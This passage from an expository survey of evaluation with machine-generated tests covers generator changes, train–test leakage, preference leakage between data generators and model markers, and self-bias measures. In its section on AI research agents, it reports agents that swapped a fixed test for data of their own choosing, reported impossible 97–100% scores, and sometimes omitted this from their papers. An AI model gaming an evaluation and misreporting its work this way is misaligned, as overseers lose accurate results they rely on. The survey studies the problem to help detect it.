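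The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo passages from the original tests and asked for new questions. Instructions designed for human writers worked badly, so they rewrote the prompts several times. With the final prompts, the model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to it removed questions with faults, such as needing outside knowledge. One researcher then checked a sample by hand and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions to be valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines.

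Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared human-written and model-written questions without knowing which was which. They slightly preferred the model's questions for both tests, although the samples were too small to support a firm conclusion. The model seems to have followed the guidelines more literally than the human writers did. If the evaluators had stopped there, they might have concluded that the model could replace the human writers.

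Gill and colleagues then gave both versions to five models from 2024 and early 2025. They used only valid questions, and for the new ones they required at least two of three people to agree on the answer. The DROP scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
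| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 points on DROP. The checks may explain some of this, because throwing out questions on which people disagree probably removes some hard ones along with the ambiguous ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts, which made more of the questions valid, may also have made them easier. They do not rule out that a different model or prompt would produce harder questions.

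More surprisingly, the order of the five models stayed the same on DROP, where scores rose most, but changed on CondaQA, where they rose much less. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first and Llama from first to third, and the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.3.

An easier test reverses the order of two systems only if the lower-scoring one gains enough more than the other to overcome the original lead. On the human-written CondaQA questions, Llama was 11.2 points ahead of GPT-4o. On the easier version, Llama gained 0.4 points and GPT-4o gained 14.3, which put GPT-4o ahead by 2.7 points. On DROP, the gains were larger but more even, between 16.6 and 24.1 points, and no model overtook another.

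Chance may have contributed to the CondaQA result. The percentages for the human-written version are consistent with a sample of about 116 questions, for which the usual margin of error is about 8 points either way. But Gill and colleagues found a similar change on a stricter measure, which counts how often a model answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, the original and three with small edits. Llama fell from 51.2% on the human-written version to 36.4% on the model-written one, from first place to last, while GPT-4o rose from 37.2% to 47.7%. Using the model-written CondaQA to choose between these models would be unwise.

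### When a second model writes the same test

Replacing one language model with another may be a smaller change than replacing people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested this with models that act as judges. Each judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. GPT-4o wrote the worse answer in 2,092 pairs by planting one error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing important condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the worse answers for part of the test, so the researchers could compare the two generators.

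Claude's pairs were consistently harder, by up to 40 points, even though the errors in the two sets were rated similarly subtle. The order of the seven judges changed little. On four of the five measures compared, the rank correlation between the two sets was at least 0.84. With seven judges, a correlation that high still allows one judge to move two places, or three pairs of neighbours to swap. The rankings are therefore good enough to separate strong judges from weak ones, but not to choose between two with similar scores.

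The 40-point difference also shows why a panel is a better measure of difficulty than a rating. GPT-4o rated the subtlety of each planted error on a five-point scale, but its ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 in magnitude with the judges' performance. That is too weak for the ratings to be used to make two tests equally hard.

Evaluators also have to be careful when they use the panel's results to select test items. Most judges scored above 90% on most parts of the full test, so Li and colleagues made a harder subset from the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.3 points lower than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on the omission pairs in this subset. Li and colleagues recognised that choosing items by the judges' own errors was circular, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro make another hard set of 139 pairs without using those errors. Sonnet scored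 3.4 points higher than Haiku on the omission pairs in that set, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the order changes as well as the scores

Scores can fall a long way without changing the rank order. Li and colleagues also used JudgeBench, an existing set of answer pairs, and JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version with features meant to mislead judges. They showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order, and measured how often it picked the right answer both times. The average score was 30.7 points lower on JudgeBench-Pro, but all seven judges kept their places. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell the most, by 50.8 points. It stayed ahead of GPT-4o, the next judge down, because it had started 15.3 points ahead and GPT-4o fell by 40.1 points.

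The order is less stable when the new generator writes a different mix of items. On the hard set from Gemini, Sonnet was the best of the seven judges overall at 76.3%, and GPT-4o-mini was the worst at 51.1%. But on the pairs with an omitted condition, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.7% and Sonnet 36.7%. If a generator wrote mostly omissions, GPT-4o-mini could therefore rank above Sonnet. Only 30 pairs had an omitted condition, so this reversal is uncertain. A change of subject also changed which judge came first. Sonnet led on Li and colleagues' own test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led on JudgeBench, which has more reasoning, mathematics and coding.

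An evaluator who replaces a generator should therefore expect different scores, even if the new generator follows the same instructions. The rank order of the systems is likely to hold if their scores are far apart and the items still cover the same skills in similar proportions. If the scores are close, or the mix of items has changed, the evaluator needs to check the order with a panel.

Even if a panel of outside systems ranks in the same order on both tests, that result can't be used to compare systems that trained on the generators. The largest reversals in this section were between such systems, including the integration networks and the dialogue systems. A system can have an advantage on tests from the generator it trained on, and the panel's results can't show how large that advantage is because the panel trained on neither generator.

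## Finding leakage between self-generated training and test sets

A system may do well on tests from the generator that made its training data partly because many test items are near-duplicates of training items, with only the constants or names changed. Builders usually shuffle the generated items, hold some back for the test, and delete any test item that also appears in the training set. This removes exact copies but not near-duplicates.

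### How a random split can leak

Suppose a generator works from 10,000 *skeletons*, which are problems with the constants taken out. In the skeleton ax cos bx, for example, the generator replaces a and b with whole numbers from 1 to 100. If every skeleton has two such constants, the generator can produce 100 million different problems. The builders draw 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items at random. Each test item has about a 20,000 in 100 million chance, or 0.02%, of exactly matching a training item, so a search for exact copies would find about one.

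Skeletons repeat far more often. If all 10,000 are equally likely, the chance that a given training item has a different skeleton from a given test item is 1 − 1/10,000. The chance that all 20,000 training items do is:

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻² ≈ 0.14

About 86% of test items therefore share a skeleton with at least one training item. The share depends on the average number of training items per skeleton, which is two here. With 10,000 training items the share would be 63%, and with 50,000 it would be over 99%. Generating more training data is the usual way to improve the system, but it also increases the overlap.

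Real generators produce some skeletons much more often than others, so a common skeleton will almost always appear in both sets, while a rare one may appear only in the test set.

The overlap weakens the claim that the system can integrate functions, because the system may have learned 10,000 separate solution methods rather than the rules behind them. The narrower claim that it solves 90% of the problems this generator produces still holds, because future problems will repeat skeletons from the training set at the same rate.

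### How to check for near-duplicates

A leakage check converts every item to a standard format, counts the matches between the training and test sets, rescores the system on the test items without a match, and then tests it on deliberately altered items.

A *normal form* of an item leaves out details that shouldn't matter. For integrals, a program can replace every constant with the same marker, so that 3x cos 2x and 5x cos 7x become identical. It can also name the variables in a standard order and sort the terms of each sum.

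Other kinds of data need different methods. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) compared synthetic training text with test questions by converting both to lower case and looking for shared runs of 6 to 13 word pieces. Earlier work used runs of 13. Shorter runs catch more real overlap but also produce more false matches. For images, *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising data-centre hardware, computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each picture and groups pictures whose fingerprints differ from that of a central picture by at most six bits.

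Choosing a normal form takes judgement. If it ignores constants and signs, it treats 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) as the same problem, but the first integrates to arctan x and the second to an expression with logarithms. If it doesn't sort terms, it won't match x + sin x with sin x + x. An evaluator should read a sample of the matches and near misses before trusting the number of matches.

The *leakage rate* is the share of test items with a match in the training set. Under a random split, it would have been 75% for the pictures in *E-Waste-Bench*.

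The next step is to score the system separately on the matched and unmatched items. The inflation is the overall score minus the score on unmatched items, which works out as:

inflation = share of items matched × (score on matched items − score on unmatched items)

For example, System A could score 90% overall by scoring 95% on the 86% of items with a match and 60% on the rest. The inflation would then be 30 points. If A scored 90% on both groups, the inflation would be zero, even though the leakage rate would be the same.

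Rescoring can mislead because the unmatched items may be harder. They have rare skeletons, which are often long. Researchers can check this by testing a panel of outside systems on the matched and unmatched items, as they do when comparing generators. If the panel also does worse on the unmatched items, difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

A cleaner method, though it takes more compute, is to delete the matching items from the training set, retrain, and give the same test again. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) did this for the UCR archive, a collection of 128 time-series datasets used to compare classifiers. In 17 of the datasets, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series, and in one of those, 37% of the test series were copies. Removing the copies from the training data lowered accuracy on several datasets.

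### What the check found in the integration data

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues applied the first two steps to Lample and Charton's data. They replaced every constant with a marker, then also changed every minus sign to a plus, and counted how many test items were still absent from the training set.

| Generator | Test items | New, ignoring constants | New, ignoring constants and signs |
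|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 80% | 75% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 44% | 35% |
| By parts | 7,777 | 30% | 24% |

About three-quarters of the by-parts test items had a near-duplicate in the training set. Length probably explains much of the difference between generators, because forward and by-parts questions are much shorter than backward ones, and there are far fewer short skeletons than long ones.

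Barket and colleagues cite these figures as a possible case of leakage and as a reason to build a different generator. But Piotrowski and colleagues did not rescore Lample and Charton's networks on the new items, so the figures alone don't show how much the overlap raised the scores.

If the published scores come from the same test files, the near-duplicates added at most about 2 points to the by-parts score and 5 to the forward score, even though most items in both tests had a match. The network trained on by-parts data scored 99.3% on the by-parts test, which is about 54 mistakes in 7,777 items. Even if all 54 were among the 1,895 new items, the network still solved 97% of those. The same calculation for the forward network, which scored 97.2%, gives at least 92% on new items.

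Piotrowski and colleagues rescored their own models, which rewrote polynomials in a standard form, for example turning x(x + 1) + 1 into x² + x + 1. In each test set, 5–15% of the items were training items with the variables renamed. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The renamed items may still have been much easier for the models, since so few items have little effect on overall accuracy. If renamed items make up 10% of a test and removing them lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, the models scored 15 points higher on them than on the rest.

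The same amount of overlap can also help one system more than another. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) added copies of test rows to the training data of tabular models, using a collection of 2,047 datasets. With 10% duplication, the average score inflation divided by its standard deviation across datasets was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which stores only summary statistics, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can memorise single rows. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text and images. A high leakage rate is a reason to rescore a system, but it does not measure how much the score is inflated.

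### What happened when the problems changed slightly

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, did the equivalent of the last step on the version of Lample and Charton's published network trained on all three generators. They took held-out problems that the network had solved and changed each one in a way that a simple rule can handle. For instance, multiplying a function by 5 multiplies its integral by 5. The table shows the share of altered problems that the network failed.

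| Change to problems the network had solved | Failed, one answer allowed | Failed, ten answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a constant from 1 to 100 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Divide by a constant from 1 to 100 | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Add eˣ | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Add log x | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Add two solved problems together | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Add four solved problems together | 79.2% | 69.0% |

The network also had trouble with some very simple functions. When allowed one answer, it failed on 45.5% of problems of the form ax⁴². It integrated 26x⁴² correctly, but for 88x⁴² it gave 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³. Unfamiliar numbers can't explain this, since 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data were between 1 and 100. Length doesn't explain the failures on sums of held-out problems either, because Welleck and colleagues used only short problems to keep the sums within the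 lengths seen in training.

Some of these failure rates depend heavily on how many answers the network is allowed to give. With 50 answers, it solved every ax⁴² problem. With ten, it failed on 5.8% of the multiplied problems, not far above its 4.4% failure rate on the ordinary forward test.

A matched skeleton helps, but the network can still get near-duplicates wrong. It failed on about one in seven of the rescaled problems, which differ from solved ones only by a constant.

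Failure on altered items also doesn't prove leakage. A network that had never seen anything like the test could fail in the same way if it had learned a rule imperfectly. Either way, even the network trained on all three generators had not fully learned some basic rules of integration.

Evaluators should choose the alterations before seeing the results. Welleck and colleagues also wrote a program that mutates problems and keeps those the network gets wrong. It found, for example, that the network solved 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. A search like this can show what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are, because it discards the problems the network solves.

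### Data generated before the split

Many generators produce variations of existing examples. If the builders split the data into training and test sets after generating it, variations of one original end up in both. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, call this *synthesis leakage*.

SMOTE, a standard method for adding examples of a rare class, can cause leakage if it is used before the data is split into training and test sets. It picks a rare example, finds its nearest neighbours in the same class, and creates a new point on the line between the example and one neighbour. Suppose two patients with a rare disease have blood readings of (2, 4) and (4, 8). SMOTE might add an artificial patient at (3, 6). If the second real patient then goes into the test set and the artificial one into the training set, the system trains on a point made partly from a test item.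 Some methods that shrink a common class can leak in the same way, because they replace a cluster of examples with its average, which may include test items.

When a language model generates questions, almost every test question can have another version in the training set. Suppose a model writes five paraphrases of each human-written question, and the builders then put a random 80% of all the questions into the training set. A test question has no other version in the training set only if all five other versions also land in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A check based on matching words could miss most of these overlaps, since paraphrases use different words.

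### When an AI agent makes the split

AI research agents now often choose or generate the data, split it and run the test themselves. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system of the same name that did all this and then wrote up the results. Reviewers scored one of its papers high enough for acceptance at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, but the system's makers withdrew it, as they had planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

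The paper tested a training method on arithmetic expressions that the agent had generated. The human team inspected the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. The reviewers mainly criticized other things, such as the explanation of the method and the narrow range of networks tested. The paper reported that the method did not help, so the overlap did not create a false success, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to trust.

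Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI agents would train on test data. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes, so no agent could have seen it before. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would show that something had gone wrong.

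Neither The AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. In four of those five, it reported scores of 97% to 100%, well above what was possible on the real test. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, with less effect on its scores. The agents' papers sometimes left this out, so a reader might not have known that the agent had replaced a fixed test with one of its own choosing.

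Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find leakage in 200 projects, half of which had it. The researchers had to plant most of the leakage themselves by editing the agents' code. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 45.5% of the time, no better than chance. Given the code and logs as well, it was right 80% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 22% of the clean projects. The agents in this study are old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Evaluators will still need the code and logs, because they can't check how an agent split the data if the paper omits it.

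Some newer systems check for leakage. The agents in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) can bring in outside data only through a leakage filter they don't control. *DataMaster* (2026), which searches the web for training data, blocks known test pages, removes exact copies of test items and records where each example came from. Removing exact copies would miss near-duplicates, so the paper also checks for partial overlap with one test of science questions, and finds no close matches among 7,479 training examples. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses separate agents to audit the research record, prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads.

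### Preference leakage

Leakage can also occur when the training and test questions have nothing in common. If a language model writes the training data and later marks the test, a system trained on that data picks up the model's style, and the model may reward that style when marking. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Comparing test items with training items can't detect it, because the leaked information is about the marking.

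They distinguish three ways in which the generator and the marker can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers built it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies each of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using a different large model's answers for each copy. The students answered questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models compared the students' answers in pairs.

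The *preference leakage score* measures how much better students do when their own generator is the marker. Suppose the student trained on GPT-4o's answers beats the one trained on Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the marker, but in 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate with GPT-4o as marker is 20% above average (60/50 = 1.2). If there are no ties, the Gemini-trained student wins 60% with Gemini as marker and 40% with GPT-4o, which also puts it 20% above its average with its own generator. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 20%.

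The score, averaged over the two tests, was between 16% and 28% in all four comparisons that involved Gemini. It was close to zero when GPT-4o was compared with Llama, at −0.1% with one kind of student and 1.7% with the other. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama favor similar answers. Like the sum of the two self-biases in the earlier two-system example, the score doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each marker.

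Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and marker, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relationship between generator and marker | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same training prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different training prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

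In an evenly matched pair, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own generator marks them and 38% when the other generator does. In the inheritance rows, a student trained on a large model's answers wrote the training data for a new student, whose work the large model then marked. The effect was almost as large as in the direct case, so it can pass through an intermediate model.

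The score also depends on the type of training. It was 23.6% for students that learned to imitate the generator's answers, 5.2% for students that learned from the generator's choices of the better of two answers, and −2.7% for students that only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt. In mixed training data, the score rose with the share that came from the generator, and there was no clear level below which the problem disappeared.

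When asked to recognise their own students' answers, the markers did about as well as random guessing, so they were not knowingly favouring them. But the answers carried traces of the generator, since a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the effect in that pairing.

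### Preventing leakage

The most reliable method is to split before generating the data. In the example with 10,000 skeletons, the builders could reserve 1,000 for the test and use the rest for training. No test item would then share a skeleton with a training item, however much data they generated.

For text, this means dividing everything the generator draws on. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which generates Portuguese legal messages to train a classifier, divides its themes, vocabulary, templates, key phrases and invented organisations into four groups before producing any text. No item, or paraphrase of it, appears in more than one group. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, keeps all variants of a trap question in the same set. In each subject, it uses 18 families of questions to develop the test and 42 for the reported scores.

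If the generator works from existing examples, the builders should split those examples into training and test sets before generating new data. If the synthetic data has already been generated, they can sometimes trace it to its source examples. *Open Annotations and Synthetic Data for Field Localisation in Indian Bank Cheques* (2026) matched 235 synthetic images to the real cheques they were made from and excluded 41 whose originals were in the validation or test sets. The remaining 194 were used for training, and the test set contained only real cheques.

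If there are no records of where items came from, builders can group similar items and assign whole groups to one side. *Refnd* (2026) compared ways of doing this for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A random split left many test sequences nearly identical to a training sequence. An existing grouping tool still left a substantial number of close pairs, and the paper's own method left only a few. Because these methods are imperfect, the finished split is worth checking with a second measure of similarity. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) did this for patents written by a language model. It removed training texts worded very similarly to a test document, then compared the rest with the test documents using a model that represents meaning, and found no very close pairs by that measure either.

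None of these splits removes the generator's other patterns, such as the lengths and functions it produces most often. The forward-trained integration network solved at least 92% of forward problems with new skeletons, by the calculation above, but failed on most backward problems. Builders therefore still need a test from a separate source. Barket and colleagues suggest the 72,000 problems that come with RUBI, a rule-based integration program, which are enough to test a large network but too few to train one. Many of these problems come from textbooks and papers.

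A language model that marks a test should come from a different family than the generator. Builders can't always be sure that it does, because most developers don't disclose what their models trained on, and one company may have trained its model on another's output. Where the subject allows, questions with definite answers are safer. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics and similar questions, and a program that checks answers against a key doesn't score them on style.

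## Measuring the advantage a system has on its own test

To separate self-bias from ability and difficulty, an evaluator needs two more sets of scores. Other systems' scores on the same test show how hard the test is, and the system's scores on a test from another source show how good the system is.

### A formula for self-bias

Yuan and colleagues, whose seven models each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, combine these scores in a simple formula. They divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, and then compare two tests:

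relative score = model's score ÷ reference models' average score

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose System A scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%. Its relative score is 84/70 = 1.2. On a human-written test, A scores 66% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.1. A's self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.1, or 10% of the reference average. On A's own test, that equals 7 percentage points, and the additive model also measured self-bias in points.

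The formula assumes that an easier or harder test multiplies every model's score by the same factor. This can't be true near the top of the scale. If the reference models average 90% on A's test, A's relative score there can't exceed 100/90, or 1.11. If A scores 60% on a human-written test where the others average 50%, its relative score there is 1.2. The formula would then give A a self-bias of −0.09 even if A answered every question on its own test correctly.

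It also assumes that the human-written test covers the same skills and that no model saw it in training. If A had memorised some of the human-written questions and scored 72% instead of 66%, its relative score would be 1.2 on both tests and its self-bias would appear to be zero. Contamination also raises the reference average on the human-written test, which lowers the relative scores of models that never saw the questions and makes their self-bias look larger.

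Yuan and colleagues looked for contamination with ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human-written test from its results on machine-written ones. A score well above the prediction suggests that the test questions were in the model's training data. ConStat flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, and these were the models that had done relatively badly on machine-written tests. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because a model that is worse at machine-written questions for other reasons could show the same pattern.

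### What the seven models showed

The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Contamination can't explain these averages. The same seven models served as the reference set, so their relative scores on the human-written test must average exactly 1, however many had trained on it. Contamination can make one model's self-bias look smaller and another's larger, but the average stays the same. An average of 0.103 means a model typically scored about 10% above the group's average on its own test.

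Differences in test difficulty could explain part of the measured advantage. If strong models wrote hard tests and weak models wrote easy ones, the strong models would score far above the average on their own tests, and the weak models only slightly below it on theirs. The average advantage would then be above zero even without any self-bias. A smaller error lowers the measured advantage, because each model's own score is included in the average it is compared with. Among seven equally good models, a true advantage of 12% would be measured as about 10%.

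To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply one part of the test at a time. When a model's questions needed neutral wording and answers, they used OpenAI's o3-mini because human annotators would have been too expensive.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (it paraphrased human-written questions) | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics (o3-mini reworded and answered its questions) | 0.025 | 0.008 |
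| Answer key (it answered human-written questions) | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the self-bias on the complete tests (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so the effects overlap or partly cancel. The ranking of the effects is therefore clearer than their exact shares. The key's effect is nearly four times the next largest in mathematics and seven times in language understanding.

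### How a faulty key rewards its author

Suppose a model writes a test, and its answer key is right on 85% of the items. When the model later takes the test, it answers 95% of those items correctly. On the other 15%, it repeats the key's wrong answer 70% of the time and gives the true answer 10% of the time. A second model gives the true answer to 90% of the items in both groups, and where the key is wrong, it matches the key 5% of the time.

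| Share of all items | Author | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a correct key | 80.75% | 76.5% |
| Matches a wrong key | 10.5% | 0.75% |
| **Score on the test** | **91.25%** | **77.25%** |
| Right, but the key is wrong | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| **True score** | **82.25%** | **90%** |

The rival is nearly 8 points better than the author but scores 14 points lower. For either model, the error in the score is:

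score − true score = share of wrong keys × (chance of matching the wrong key − chance of being right on those items)

The distortion is +9 points for the author and −12.75 for the rival. More than half of it therefore comes from marking the rival's correct answers wrong, which would not be detectable from the author's score alone.

An answer key that is 85% correct is realistic. o3-mini checked the mathematics tests that Yuan and colleagues' models wrote and marked 88% of the answers in the keys correct on average, with a range of 82% to 93% depending on which model wrote the test.

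Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, match their own keys at least as often as they match one another's. The reason is that a model's answers follow its own habits. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y. Model A answers X 80% of the time and B answers X 40% of the time. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For B the figure is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so the average is 0.60. If one writes the key and the other takes the test, they match with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. For two models, the difference is always half the sum of the squared differences between their answer probabilities:

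½ × [(0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.2 − 0.6)²] = 0.16

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the average advantage can't be either. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so it applies whether X or Y is correct. It assumes that the model answers afresh each time, and the result holds only for the average. For example, if A always answered X and B answered X 60% of the time, B would match A's key more often (60%) than its own (52%).

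### When rivals make the same mistakes

The 5% figure for the rival may be too low, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers.

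At that rate, a rival that gets 10% of the faulty items wrong would match the key on 6% of them, close to the 5% in the example. But faulty items are probably harder than average. If the rival got only half of them right, it would match the key on 30%. With the same true score of 90%, it would then score 87%. Shared mistakes would shrink the author's lead to 4 points, but the rival would still rank second despite being the better model.

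A model's answer key can also inflate the scores of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. Models less accurate than the one that wrote the key scored too high, especially those from the same company, while more accurate models scored too low. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, so a key written by one would raise the other's score almost as much as its own.

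### When the key is right

If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, correcting them should remove most of it. Chen and Liu (2026) offer a small test of this in *SemVerBench*. They asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write difficult questions about software version numbers, such as whether version 1.0.5 meets the requirement ">1". (In some programming tools it doesn't, because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later.) They discarded the models' own answers and kept a question only if two independently written programs agreed on the answer.

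None of the six models tested did significantly better on questions from its own company's model than on questions from the other two companies' models. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on questions from its own company's model, scoring 70.0% on them and 83.9% on the others.

Differences in question difficulty probably explain some of this. If Gemini wrote the hardest questions, it would score lower on its own and the other five models would score higher on theirs, which is what happened. Averaging the gaps over the three companies cancels the differences in difficulty and leaves an average gap of about −1 point, so there is no sign of self-bias. But each company's model contributed only 60 questions, which is too few to rule out an advantage of several points.

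### Self-bias in translation tests

Self-bias can also arise without an answer key. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, each of the three models came first on the test it had written and graded. The researchers measured each model's advantage, or self-bias, as the difference between its average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. The results below are averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. A rank of 1 is best, and ties are common.

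| Model | Rank on its own test | Rank on the others' tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 0.55 |

The bias appeared in almost every combination of model and language, with Gemini on Kurdish as the only exception.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because the other two models aren't neutral. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first, with no ties. Each would have a rank of 1 on its own test and an average rank of 2.5 on the others', for a measured advantage of 1.5. But a neutral judge would give each an average rank of 2, so the true advantage is only 1. Xu and colleagues accept that their method measures how models favour themselves relative to one another, not how far each is from the truth.

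#### Writing compared with marking

To separate the effects of writing and marking, Xu and colleagues also had each model do only one of the two jobs. When a model only wrote the passages, a separate program trained to score translations did the marking. When it only marked, the passages came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection.

| Advantage in rank when the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
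|---|---|---|---|
| Only writes the passages | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Only marks the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models had a larger advantage when they both wrote the passages and did the marking than when they only wrote the passages, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The evidence for this is clearest for Claude. GPT's advantage was larger when it only marked human-written passages than when it did both, though these results aren't strictly comparable because the passages were different. Replacing the marker would remove most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's.

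#### The link to repetitive text

Part of the advantage a model gets from writing the test passages seems to come from their lack of variety. Although the instructions asked for a range of topics, styles and lengths, each model's Bemba and Aymara passages resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' passages.

In 22.3% of Gemini's passages and 5.8% of GPT's, the same strings of words repeated at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara passages, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation left out the repetition and finished the sentence sensibly. Gemini left out repetition somewhat more often than the other models did. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba passages, 81% of Gemini's translations kept the repetition, compared with 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's.

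Claude had the largest overall advantage even though none of its passages contained broken text, so broken text can't be the whole explanation. Another cause is that a model can produce passages that are easy for it to translate. When Gemini wrote a Bemba passage and an English translation together, the passage was much easier to translate than when it wrote the passage without a translation. The difference was much smaller for GPT and Claude. But asking for passages without translations did not remove the bias.

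#### Where the bias is weak

The bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote the source text in English. For translation from Bemba into English, the three models' advantages were 0.59, 0.20 and 0.62. For English into Bemba, Gemini's was 0.15, and the other two models ranked themselves slightly lower than their peers ranked them. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write less varied text in languages they know less well.

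The pattern was similar when the models wrote and graded general chatbot questions, but less consistent than the paper suggests. Gemini's advantage was close to zero in English and Korean and 0.39 in Bemba. Claude's rose from about zero to 0.18. GPT's was about 0.2 in all three languages, so testing a model in a language it handles well does not always remove the advantage.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that smaller models did better on data they had generated themselves and larger ones did not. This would fit Xu and colleagues' explanation, because smaller models usually write less varied text. But the seven-model experiment shows that fairly capable models can have a clear self-bias in English when they also write the answer key.

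A self-generated test can still be useful for comparing other models. Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on translation from Bemba, with nearly the same average ranks. None of the open models had written the tests, and the gaps between them were large.

### Models as judges of their own answers

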